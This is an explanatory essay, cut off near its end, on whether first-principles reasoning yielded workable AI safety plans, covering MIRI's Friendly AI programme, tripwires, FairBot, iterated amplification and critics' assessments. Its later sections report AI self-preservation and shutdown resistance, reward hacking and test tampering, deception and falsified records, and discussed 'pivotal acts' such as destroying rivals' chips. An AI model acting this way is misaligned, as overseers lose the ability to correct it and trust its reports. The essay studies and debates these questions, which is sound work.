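# Can reasoning from first principles produce workable AI safety plans when the effects of actions are poorly known?

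## What is the disagreement about?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of its work deals with systems already in use, but one branch, which took shape in the early 2000s, deals with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built such a machine, so the people who first worried about it reasoned from first principles. They started from general assumptions about intelligence, goals and incentives and worked out what the machine would do and how to prepare for it. The disagreement is over how far people can rely on this reasoning to plan for a machine that doesn't exist, using methods nobody has tried.

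The dispute was already present in a conversation between Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had taken up the cause of AI risk (GiveWell 2011). Tallinn wanted researchers to develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the range of the human intellect) if its behaviour departed from expected norms. Karnofsky objected that this was like designing Facebook before anyone used the internet, or before computers existed. Tallinn granted the point, but said he was not treating AGI as an ordinary technological challenge. He put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and said he felt like someone with a terminal disease.

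Tallinn and Karnofsky were answering different questions. High stakes are a reason to attempt something, but they are not evidence that the attempt will succeed. Likewise, Karnofsky's doubt about tripwires was no reason to change Tallinn's estimate of the danger.

### The machines and the terms

Products such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models. Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of human writing, then train it further towards the behaviour they want. No engineer writes that behaviour line by line. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who heads Claude's maker, Anthropic, compares the process to "growing" something rather than "building" it. He lists unwanted behaviours that have appeared in AI systems: sycophancy, laziness, deception, blackmail, and cheating by hacking the software environment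 in which a model works.

Capabilities are what a system is able to do. Alignment is the work of making it pursue what its developers or users intend. Greater capability does not bring greater alignment, since a model that can write a program good enough to pass a test may also be able to tamper with the test. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document "scaling laws", which describe how models improve predictably at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. He reports no similar pattern in how models behave. In his experience, the way models generalise from millions of training environments has repeatedly surprised people. It is therefore much easier to foresee that models will become more capable than to foresee what they will be inclined to do.

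Feedback means observations that show whether an idea or action worked, early enough to correct it. A programmer who runs a faulty line of code gets feedback in seconds. Someone who founds an AI laboratory in the hope of making the technology safer may still not know after ten years whether it did, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the laboratory had never opened.

### Where the rationalists come in

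Much of the early work on superintelligence came from the rationalists, a community that studies how to reason well and is centered on the internet forum LessWrong. (Philosophers also call Descartes and Leibniz rationalists, but the two groups have no particular connection.) Their central figure, the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

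Benevolence was part of MIRI's project from the beginning. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the purpose on the institute's tax filings as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent machine would need. MIRI's own history simplifies this slightly by describing the founders' goal as speeding up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, with the turn to safety coming within about three years.

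In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recounts losing confidence in his plans for building AI. In late 2002 he looked back at proposals he had made in 1997 and concluded that, so far as they were coherent at all, carrying them out would have been fatal. He had constructed careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, which even allowed for the possibility that he was fundamentally mistaken. But he had never felt that possibility was real, and he had kept planning to build AI after noticing that making it friendly was a problem. He decided that he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code.

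Yudkowsky had arrived at the dangerous plan by reasoning, and he says further reasoning showed him the problem about six years later. No experiment prompted the change of mind. The episode could be evidence that people can correct their errors by reasoning alone, or that such errors last a long time without an outside check.

The institute turned most of its research to alignment, and Yudkowsky began to write about human reasoning. The encyclopaedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* records that from 2006 he and Robin Hanson, an economist, were the main contributors to the blog Overcoming Bias, and that he founded LessWrong in February 2009. Human reasoning matters to AI safety because, if the first serious mistake in a project may also be the last, the people running it have to catch their mistakes before they act on them.

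Shane Legg, who took the danger seriously and later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, commented under the 2008 essay that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the careful group would come second. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness was not a separate module, and that working on it meant working on AGI while ruling out large parts of the range of possible designs as unstable.

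### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Legg's comment touches on three tasks that debates about AI risk often treat as one: identifying a danger, finding a technical remedy, and predicting what an action will do.

To identify a danger, one has to show that a bad outcome is likely enough to deserve attention. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, does this from very general premises, and very little of the argument depends on how anyone builds the machine. It starts from the claim that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force. People may create agents much more intelligent than themselves, and if those agents have faulty objectives, they would plausibly have reason to seek power over humans, because power is useful for almost any objective. Carlsmith then sets out a more specific argument in six premises, so that readers can doubt them one at a time.

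A remedy, by contrast, has to fit the system that people build. The designer of a tripwire needs to know what the system can detect, what its normal behaviour looks like, and whether it can still be shut down when the alarm goes off.

Foreseeing the effects of an action requires another kind of knowledge. The effects of founding a laboratory, publishing a method or campaigning for a pause depend on how rivals, investors, governments and the public respond. *2009 Shane Legg Funding Safe AGI* quotes Legg's proposal for a parent organisation that would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. He thought that relying on one tightly constrained team would almost certainly fail. Whether he was right depends partly on whether the funded teams would share their safety work or race one another, and no theory of machine intelligence settles that. Amodei makes a similar point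 about regulation. He thinks some will be necessary, but he notes that regulations commonly backfire and that calls for extreme measures provoke a backlash.

One person's judgements of this kind can change a good deal. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist Horgan, Yudkowsky said he did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. In April 2026 he published an essay titled *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. The two statements are compatible, since a law might be the only hope and still a poor one, but a campaigner guided by the first would act differently from one guided by the second.

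A case from spaceflight separates the task of foreseeing a danger from the task of predicting what a particular action will do. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, retells the loss of Viking 1, which NASA landed on Mars in the 1970s. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The engineers foresaw that faults might appear when no technician could reach the lander, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, after the lander had operated on Mars for six years, controllers sent an update to change how the battery discharged. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The engineers were right about the danger and their remedy was sensible, but nobody foresaw the effect of this particular update. A single case can't show how often this happens, and NASA understood its lander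 far better than anyone understands a language model.

MIRI's view of the danger should also be judged separately from its remedies. MIRI says that it was among the first to recognise the danger and that its efforts failed to prevent "the current emergency". The danger could be real even if those efforts failed, but a real danger would not by itself justify MIRI's current advice to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved alignment.

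### What makes a plan workable

A warning can be true and leave everyone at a loss. A plan has to do more, and it counts as workable if it passes four tests:

1. It tells someone what to do. "Make sure AI is safe" fails here.
2. Actors who exist can carry it out, with the powers and knowledge they have or could get in time.
3. The people carrying it out can see early when it is failing.
4. It leaves room to recover if it does fail.

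Tallinn's tripwires, as they stood in 2011, did tolerably on the first test, since a researcher could at least begin to sketch one. They did badly on the rest. There was no AGI to attach a tripwire to, and Tallinn himself said that the time until anyone would need such tools was unknown. The first real sign of failure might have been a machine that nobody could shut down. Yudkowsky's decision in 2002 to write no code looks much better on the same tests. He could carry it out alone and immediately, and he could reverse it if he was wrong. However, it bound only one project, and Legg was worried about all the others.

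The last two tests matter most when people know little about the effects of their actions. A plan based on a mistaken belief can still turn out well if people discover the mistake in time to change course. That safeguard can easily fail, as it did with Viking 1, when the faulty update disabled the channel engineers would have used to repair it.

Passing all four tests does not guarantee success. A plan that fails one may still be the best available, which was roughly Tallinn's position: a patient with no proven treatment may reasonably try an unproven one. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the unproven treatment is likely to work.

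### The two positions at their strongest

Critics of first-principles planning point out that a long argument about an unobserved system contains assumptions nobody has checked. One false assumption can overturn the conclusion, and without feedback the person arguing does not find out which assumption was false. Amodei thinks the confident pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He says people who do not build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories about them turn out wrong. He also names an assumption he thinks has failed, which is that an AI will pursue a single, coherent, narrow goal. His company's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the writing they train on.

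Amodei sells the technology in question, and the models his researchers studied are not superintelligent. But he accepts what he calls a more moderate and more robust version of the pessimists' case: models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, some of those behaviours will be persistent and destructive, and in a powerful enough system that could threaten humanity. He rejects the claim that first principles show misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable, and he objects to the drastic measures that people base on that claim.

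Defenders answer that nobody can avoid reasoning beyond the evidence. Yudkowsky argues that there is no non-lethal way to test a lethal degree of superintelligence, so any plan for surviving one must extrapolate from weaker systems. An engineer who expects good results on today's models to carry over is therefore also making a claim about a machine nobody has built. In the LessWrong discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a defender of the institute made a more modest argument about timing, agreeing that a prototype of a generally intelligent system would be immensely valuable for thinking about safety but calling it imprudent to neglect the subject until one existed.

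Hardly anyone in the argument wants theory alone or experiment alone. Yudkowsky denies, with some exasperation, ever having said that people should get everything right from pure theory. Amodei warns that a dangerous trait could arise in training and never show up in tests. Still, Steinhardt (2022), in *More Is Different for AI*, describes two real camps, which he calls Engineering and Philosophy. In his experience, committed engineers regard the philosophers as confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers regard most engineering work as irrelevant to long-term safety. He came to the question mostly on the engineers' side, but with more sympathy for Philosophy than the typical machine-learning researcher, whose sympathy he put at about zero.

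The comments under *Irretrievability* narrow the disagreement. One quotes an old complaint by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that Yudkowsky shifts between two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can learn nothing about it beforehand. Readers disagreed over whether the complaint is fair, and several thought it did not apply to the 2026 essay. Another commenter accepted that there will be a first critical try, but thought the open question is how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems will still be true of stronger ones. This commenter thought the essay contains no argument that could settle how much.

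## What became of the plans that were reasoned out in advance?

MIRI originally planned to build the safe machine itself. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky imagined a small group of very able programmers doing this, and he once wrote that saving the human species came down, metaphorically, to "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement". The group would work out the mathematics of a mind that can inspect and rewrite its own code, then write a "seed AI", a modest program that would improve itself until it far exceeded its makers. By then nobody could correct its goals, so the goals had to be right at the start and survive every rewrite. Yudkowsky called such a machine a Friendly AI.

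In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed giving the machine a procedure for finding human values, because nobody could write them out in full as instructions. Under this procedure, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, the machine would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and would act where those wishes agreed. The argument for urgency was that if the first self-improving AI would soon outclass everything else, and most possible goals would be disastrous, then that AI had to be Friendly, and careful people had to build it before careless people did.

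The plan assumed that progress would come mainly from insight, so a few people without much money could build advanced AI first. It also assumed that the designers would understand their program well enough to locate its goals. Neither assumption has held for large language models. Their makers spend billions of dollars on computing power, and nobody can find a line in a model that states its goal. A third assumption, that an AI improving itself would very quickly pull ahead of all rivals, is still untested.

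MIRI never built a seed AI. In *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky explained why he did not simply plan to hand his results to others. He said he had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" and showing it how to make its AI safe, though he added that the work did not have to be done at MIRI itself. People often complain that AI companies don't use MIRI's mathematics, but they are judging that work by a goal Yudkowsky doubted from the start.

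### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

Karnofsky had published a long criticism of the institute on LessWrong in May 2012. He asked readers to suppose that it had designed a superintelligent agent, that it had a formal argument that the agent's goals were Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone then switched the agent on. He argued that people would be relying on a theory nobody had tried in those conditions, and that such a powerful machine would turn a small error in its goal into an enormous one.

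Karnofsky also thought MIRI had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool, as distinct from an agent. Google Maps, for example, works out a good route and displays it, but does not drive the car. He thought a very capable AI might work in the same way, with a person reading each plan before anyone acted on it. In that case, much of the work on Friendly goals would be unnecessary. He added that MIRI's scenario was more specific than it looked, because several separate guesses all had to be true for its work to matter.

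Yudkowsky replied that reading a plan gives little protection to someone who can't understand it, and that a machine needs a good criterion for "best" before it can recommend anything. The objection about untested theory has held up well, and MIRI itself now says that no proof could guarantee how a superintelligence would behave. Karnofsky's hope for tools has held up less well. Chatbots at first only answered questions, but companies soon let them browse, write code and carry out tasks because customers wanted this. Karnofsky came to take the danger much more seriously and began funding AI safety work in 2015.

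### Agent foundations

From about 2013 MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an idealised agent. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, later spent more than 100 hours with colleagues trying to state the case for it. In the version he found most convincing, some advanced systems will be beyond correction once they are capable enough, and even minor design mistakes in them could be catastrophic. People who have no satisfying account of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes, including kinds they have not thought of, so the argument is that they should work out that account first.

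The concern with self-modification shows why MIRI's researchers turned to logic. Suppose an AI rewrites itself a thousand times, and each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of corrupting its goals. The chance that the goals survive every rewrite is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. The researchers reasoned that testing each new version on sample problems could not make the risk per rewrite small enough, but that something like a proof that the new version keeps the old goals might.

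They also worked on how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before there is time to prove them, and on how to make a decision when other agents can predict it. A result on the second problem is a good example of what the theory delivered.

### Two programs that cooperate by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does. In a single round, defecting is therefore the rational choice under standard game theory, so both players end up with 1 point when they could have had 2.

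The players can also be computer programs, each able to read the other's code before it moves. In a 2014 paper, Yudkowsky, Christiano and four co-authors studied a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects. When two FairBots meet, both searches succeed, even though each program seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. He showed that if a formal system can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P itself.

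Write A for "the first program cooperates" and B for "the second program cooperates".

1. From the code, A is true exactly when B has a proof, and B is true exactly when A has a proof.
2. Let P be the statement "A and B". If P has a proof, then A has a proof and so does B.
3. By step 1, a proof of B makes A true, and a proof of A makes B true. So if P has a proof, P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only elementary reasoning that the formal system can carry out for itself, so it can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
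5. By Löb's theorem the system can prove P. Each program's search therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem seems surprising, but its proof is short. A method of Gödel's lets us construct a sentence S that means "if S has a proof, then P is true". Suppose S has a proof. Then the system can prove both S and the fact that S has a proof, and from these it can prove P. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. We have now shown that if S has a proof, P is true, which is S itself. So S has a proof, and P follows.

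FairBot is hard to cheat. Against a program that always defects, it finds no proof of cooperation (provided that the system is consistent), so it defects. Two FairBots do not need identical code to cooperate. Against a program that cooperates with everyone, FairBot misses a point it could have gained by defecting, and the same paper describes a more complicated program that defects in this case. FairBot as described has unlimited time to search, but Andrew Critch, another MIRI researcher, later proved a version of the result for programs that stop after a long but finite search.

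Löb's theorem also caused trouble for self-modifying AI. Ideally, such an AI could approve a successor on the grounds that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. But if the AI could prove that every statement provable in its own system of reasoning is true, it could prove every statement, including false ones. In the simplest designs, then, an agent can fully trust only successors that reason from weaker assumptions than its own. MIRI's researchers spent years looking for ways around this. Yudkowsky did not claim that solving it would clearly bring anyone closer to Friendly AI. He said that everything has to start somewhere, and that he valued problems where one can find out whether a proof works.

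This kind of research provides quick feedback, because checking a faulty proof exposes the error. But checking a theorem about FairBot tests only the mathematics, not whether future AI will resemble FairBot.

### What does not carry over to neural networks

The argument about FairBot depends on its first step, in which anyone can read from the code exactly when the program cooperates. A language model's code is a fairly short recipe for multiplying numbers, and almost the same code would run a model that behaves quite differently. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training has set. Running the model on one input doesn't establish what it will do with the next.

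Researchers have proved modest facts about small networks, such as that tiny changes to a particular image cannot alter the label a network gives it. Nobody knows how to write "cooperates with its users" as a formal statement about a network's numbers, so nobody can prove that a network cooperates. A language model also does not choose its actions by searching for proofs about other models, so Löb's theorem does not apply to its decisions.

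The idea that survives is that agents that can inspect each other may be able to cooperate where other agents would not, even with no reputation to protect. That could be useful to know, but it isn't something an engineer can install. A former MIRI research associate, whom the cooperation paper credits with its main result, now thinks agent foundations has little connection to the AI that companies are building. The associate still loves it as mathematics and philosophy, and dislikes hearing people oversell it.

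MIRI had a reasonable case for reasoning from first principles in the mid-2010s. Testing and failure analysis require knowledge of the system, and nobody had that knowledge about AGI. Logic at least let researchers build toy models and learn something general about the problem. The case is weaker now because researchers have powerful systems to examine, though none is superintelligent.

### Did MIRI want to prove AI safe?

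Critics have often summarised MIRI's aim as proving mathematically that an AI is safe, but Yudkowsky rejects that summary. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with MIRI's president Nate Soares, answers no. It argues that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because a proof about behaviour in the real world depends on assumptions about the world that could be wrong. The position is an old one. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* reports that a search found no examples of Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably friendly", and that staff try to avoid such phrases because so many people misunderstand them.

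A sceptic on LessWrong distrusted this defence because, as they remembered it, MIRI had changed its reason for working on logic without changing its conclusion that it should. They recalled MIRI first arguing that nobody could test a self-improving AI, so people had to get it provably right on the first try, and later saying that logic was a good source of toy models. A defender asked where anyone at MIRI had made the first argument, and could not find it in the quotations provided.

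Yudkowsky's denial looks correct about the whole machine. But proof did have a narrower role in the plan, to give strong assurance that rewriting the program would preserve its goals. That requires a program whose reasoning people can follow, and deep learning has not produced one.

### Dewey's assessment in 2017

By 2017 Dewey could compare agent foundations with a fast-growing field of machine learning. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about any advanced AI they could not describe well enough to trust. But he doubted whether MIRI's research would provide that description.

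He put the chance that the work would apply to advanced AI at roughly 25%. Even if it reached maturity and researchers did little else on alignment, he gave it only about a 20% chance of helping significantly when people first became able to build advanced AI. Allowing for other research lowered his estimate to around 10%, the figure he thought should guide funding. He expected some of his judgements to be badly calibrated and said he did not know which.

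Dewey's main reason was that he could find no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The nearest example was AIXI, a formal definition of a perfect learner with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished researchers told him it had inspired them, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. Much of his remaining 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the machine learning of 2017. That is less likely now, because the leading systems of 2026 are still neural networks, but a later generation could be different.

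Dewey also counted it against MIRI's work that few AI researchers admired it. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and now does agent foundations himself, objects that this meant deferring to people who did not yet take AGI seriously. The objection is only partly fair, because the evidence Dewey weighed most heavily was the opinion of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who did take the danger seriously. He also acknowledged a counterexample in philosophical decision theory, where he believed MIRI had made a significant advance even though few professional philosophers had taken it up.

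### Christiano's iterated amplification

Dewey lowered his estimate from 20% to 10%, largely because a different approach looked better to him. He put about 75% on research in which AI systems use human examples and human approval to learn to reason, and he drew heavily on Paul Christiano's writings. That approach was also mostly unbuilt, so Dewey was largely comparing one theoretical proposal with another.

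Christiano started from a different assumption, that people might well build advanced AI with methods much like existing machine learning, and he thought a safety plan should work in that case. The obvious way to train such a system is to have people judge its answers, but this fails when the answers are too hard for people to judge. He proposed iterated amplification as a way to extend human judgement.

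Suppose an engineer has to decide whether a bridge design is safe, and has several copies of a weak AI model. The engineer asks one copy about the loads, another about the steel and a third about the foundations, then combines their answers into a better judgement than the engineer or a single copy could reach alone. Christiano called this step amplification. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, which he called distillation. The new model becomes the engineer's assistant for harder questions, and the two steps repeat. If all goes well, the model grows more capable while every answer it learns from still comes from a process that a person directed.

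For iterated amplification to work, people must be able to divide hard questions into parts that someone can answer without understanding the whole. Small errors must not build up from one round to the next. The distilled model must also learn to give the answers without acquiring unintended goals. Christiano argued for these conditions at length, but he could not show by argument whether they hold for the questions that matter most.

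In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, tested iterated amplification on five kinds of algorithmic puzzle, including finding the shortest path through a network. A fixed procedure stood in for the human who divides up the questions. The models learned to solve the puzzles without ever seeing the correct answers, and took only modestly longer than models that had been given them. This showed that the training loop could work, but because they had chosen puzzles that were known to divide neatly, it did not test the harder assumption that other questions can be divided up too.

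A harder trial came in 2021, when a team at OpenAI that included Christiano used the same idea to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the book. About one summary in twenty matched the quality of those written by humans. Many of the others read like lists of events, as one would expect if dividing a book into passages loses part of its meaning.

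Christiano left OpenAI that year and turned to the problem of how to get a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check, which dividing up questions may not solve. Iterated amplification never became the standard way to train AI. Companies adopted RLHF, a simpler method that Christiano had also helped develop. Amplification still influenced later research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. It was also easier to learn from than the Friendly AI plan, because researchers could try small versions of it on the models they had.

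### MIRI changes course

In 2017 MIRI began a programme, alongside agent foundations, to look for new foundations for machine learning that people could understand from the outset. It kept most of the work private because it feared helping others build dangerous AI faster. The secrecy may have been prudent, but it also prevented outsiders from finding the mistakes.

In December 2020 MIRI reported that this programme had made limited progress. Its research leaders no longer had enough hope in the programme to make it their main effort, and were looking for something better. Asked later about MIRI's plan for solving alignment, a staff member said that it did not have one. The institute was funding ideas that offered even a little hope, and knew of none that offered a significant amount.

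*MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* describes technical research as the institute's main focus from 2000 until about 2022. MIRI has since concentrated on policy and on warning the public, and it now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, though it still supports a small amount of technical work. In the comments, an employee giving a personal opinion calls the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" because its ideas became basic to discussions of agency. The same employee says that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. When another commenter asked how MIRI knew which of its projects had succeeded, the reply offered impressions but no measure that an outsider could apply.

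### Refuted, unfinished or overtaken

Some of the reasoning behind these plans was correct. The theorem about FairBot remains true whatever engineers build, but the wider theory of agency is unfinished. A critic told Ngo that intelligence is probably too messy for theories like those of physics, which would have to make absurdly simplified assumptions. Ngo, who thinks the theory could still succeed, replied that motion must have looked hopelessly complicated before Newton, as life did before Darwin. Few people have worked on the problem, so slow progress is weak evidence that no such theory exists, though it is much stronger evidence against a plan that needed the theory before other people built superintelligence.

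The Friendly AI plan was mainly overtaken by a different technology, which produced far more capable machines than MIRI's methods had, without anyone first understanding how they think. If experience has refuted any claim in the plan, it is that people would need deep insight into minds before they could build anything so general. Iterated amplification fits present technology much better. Some tests of its central assumption, that hard questions can be divided up, have been discouraging, but none has been decisive.

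The employee who commented on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* also argues that Yudkowsky's case never depended on whether AI came from deep learning or from hand-written rules, because a sufficiently powerful system of either kind would be very hard to make safe. That may be a good defence of the warning, but it doesn't defend the remedies, which did depend on what kind of machine people would build.

### Was the plan to build Friendly AI bad from the start?

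Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues that the Friendly AI plan was bad even if alignment was easy, for reasons that were already available in 2013. If this is right, the plan can't be defended by saying that nobody knew in 2013 how hard alignment would be, so it was worth trying in case it was easy. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and early figure in cryptocurrency, had been arguing against the plan since 2004.

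Wei Dai's best argument against MIRI's plan is that a small team working fast and in secret could never have good grounds for believing it had found every hidden problem before switching the machine on. The plan was pointless if the team was too cautious to switch it on, and reckless if they did so anyway. He compares this to cryptography, where researchers sometimes discover years later that a published security proof rested on a false assumption, even though the whole field was free to examine it. He also objects that the team would have built its own disputed moral philosophy into the machine and gained power over a world that had mostly not agreed to the project. He thinks the plan also encouraged others to join the AI race.

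Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, took the other side in the comments, partly as devil's advocate. He understood the case for the plan to be that it was very bad but every other plan was worse, so listing its faults would not refute it. He argued that a large international project would also have hidden problems and involve disputed philosophy. Wei Dai's alternative was to delay AI while raising human intelligence, for example through embryo selection, so that more capable people could work on the problem later. Byrnes replied that more geniuses would speed up dangerous research as well as safety research. He is right that the plan has to be compared with alternatives, but if nobody could responsibly take its last step, it is hard to see why it was better than waiting.

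People who knew MIRI also disagree about how long it held the plan. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says that during his roughly ten years of close contact with MIRI, its researchers were trying to make technical progress, build a research field and improve the judgement of important decision-makers. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, remembers talk of "pivotal acts", single interventions large enough to end the danger, such as using an AI to melt all the specialised chips that other AI projects needed. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, colleagues told her the act had to be much bigger. She is unsure whether they expected MIRI to carry it out. After talking to both of them, Wei Dai stopped describing the goal as taking over the world and called the planned AI "world-altering". MIRI clearly meant to build such a machine in its early years. For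 the period after about 2015, the evidence is mostly people's memories, which are hard to check because of MIRI's secrecy.

Wei Dai raised the matter again in 2026, when Ngo published a history of the alignment field that criticized the field's funders much more than MIRI. Ngo replied that MIRI's plan had failed gracefully. The researchers could not complete its first step, which was to solve agent foundations, but they had built nothing dangerous. If they had succeeded, they would have understood agency far better and been less confused about what to do next.

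That is a fair account of what happened, but the research failed gracefully because it fell so far short. A team whose theory was nearly right would have had a design it believed in, rivals close behind it, and no safe way to discover the remaining error. Wei Dai says that if Yudkowsky's ideas had come closer to working, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world. Ngo's defence holds only if the team could have told a solved theory from an almost solved one, and Wei Dai argues that it had no way to do so.

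## Have predictions about AI behaviour made from first principles come true?

A wrong prediction is harder to excuse than a failed plan, which may have failed because nobody finished it or because other people built something else first. MIRI and the writers around it made many claims about how advanced AI would behave, mostly before capable language models existed. Those claims can now be compared with how such models behave.

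A successful prediction supports first-principles reasoning only to the extent that rival views made the outcome less likely. If an event was 80% likely under both of two theories, it favours neither. If it was 80% likely under one and 20% likely under the other, it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by four. The two rivals that matter here are the ordinary engineering view that a system trained to score well will learn whatever raises its score, and the view that language models copy the people and characters in the text they learn from, including their faults.

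### What the early writers predicted

The best-known prediction is that sufficiently advanced AI will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, whatever its design. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that these "drives" would arise even without a fear of death, because a machine can pursue almost any goal better if it stays switched on and controls more resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this idea instrumental convergence. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* added the prediction that an AI with bad goals might deceive its overseers, behaving well while it was weak because they could still correct it, and turning on them once it was strong.

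*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) collects several of MIRI's old statements and argues that some have aged badly. In a 2017 research agenda, MIRI warned that a superintelligent system might find "clever, unintended ways" to achieve its goals. Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In 2010 Yudkowsky applauded another commenter's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has since said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for instance before it could match humans in general science.

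Few of these writers said what result would have proved them wrong, so the tests in the second column are based on a fairly strict reading of what they wrote.

| Prediction | What would have counted against it | Observed by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and resource-seeking will appear "unless explicitly counteracted" (Omohundro, 2007) | Capable agents that never resist shutdown or take resources when this would help, even without training against it | Agents sometimes do both, seldom in ordinary conditions and more often when no permitted route works | Partly borne out |
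| AI will exploit the letter of its objective, in "clever, unintended ways" (MIRI, 2017) | Systems that leave loopholes in their scoring alone | Agents often exploit scoring rules, but chatbots usually take requests as people mean them | Borne out for scores, not for ordinary requests |
| AI will deceive its overseers, behaving well until it is strong (Bostrom, 2014; paraphrase) | Misaligned systems that make no attempt to hide it | Models deceive in some tests, and agents have falsified their own records, but nobody has observed a long wait for strength | Partly borne out |
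| Extracting human preferences will be "no easy task" (Soares, 2016) | AI that reports human judgements about as well as a person can | Language models do this | Not borne out for stating values; not yet testable for whether a superintelligence would hold them |
| Self-improving AI will represent its goals "as economic utility functions" (Omohundro, 2007), and so act as a single-minded optimiser | Mixed and changeable motives that persist as systems grow more capable | Models show many humanlike dispositions, which vary with the situation | Not borne out in present systems |
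| Very rapid takeoff: world control is "only modestly harder" than English (a line Yudkowsky endorsed, 2010) | A gap of decades between fluent English and overwhelming power | Fluent models have existed for years and none controls the world, though AI now helps to build its successors | Not yet testable |
| Fluent language will arrive only shortly before human-level AI (an expectation Bensinger described in 2023) | Fluent AI that is well short of humans in science | GPT-3 and GPT-4 fitted this description | Not borne out |

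The 2010 remark about takeoff has not yet been proven wrong, because its deadline has not passed. It came from an exchange about how long AI would need to get from understanding English to controlling the Earth. The commenter compared this with chess, where computers had needed a few decades to get from making legal moves to beating grandmasters, and doubted that AI would need that long. Amodei describes the growth of AI abilities so far as smooth, but he also says that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and is speeding up work on the next generation.

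### Do AI agents protect themselves?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve many different goals. The second is that many intelligent agents will pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

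Early experiments on whether models pursue survival were hard to interpret. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI "scheming", describes one in which models had to solve a series of maths problems and were told partway through to shut themselves down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. But *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Rajamanoharan and Nanda thought conflicting instructions might be the cause. A model can't both finish the problems and shut down halfway through them, so carrying on may show only which instruction it gave more weight.

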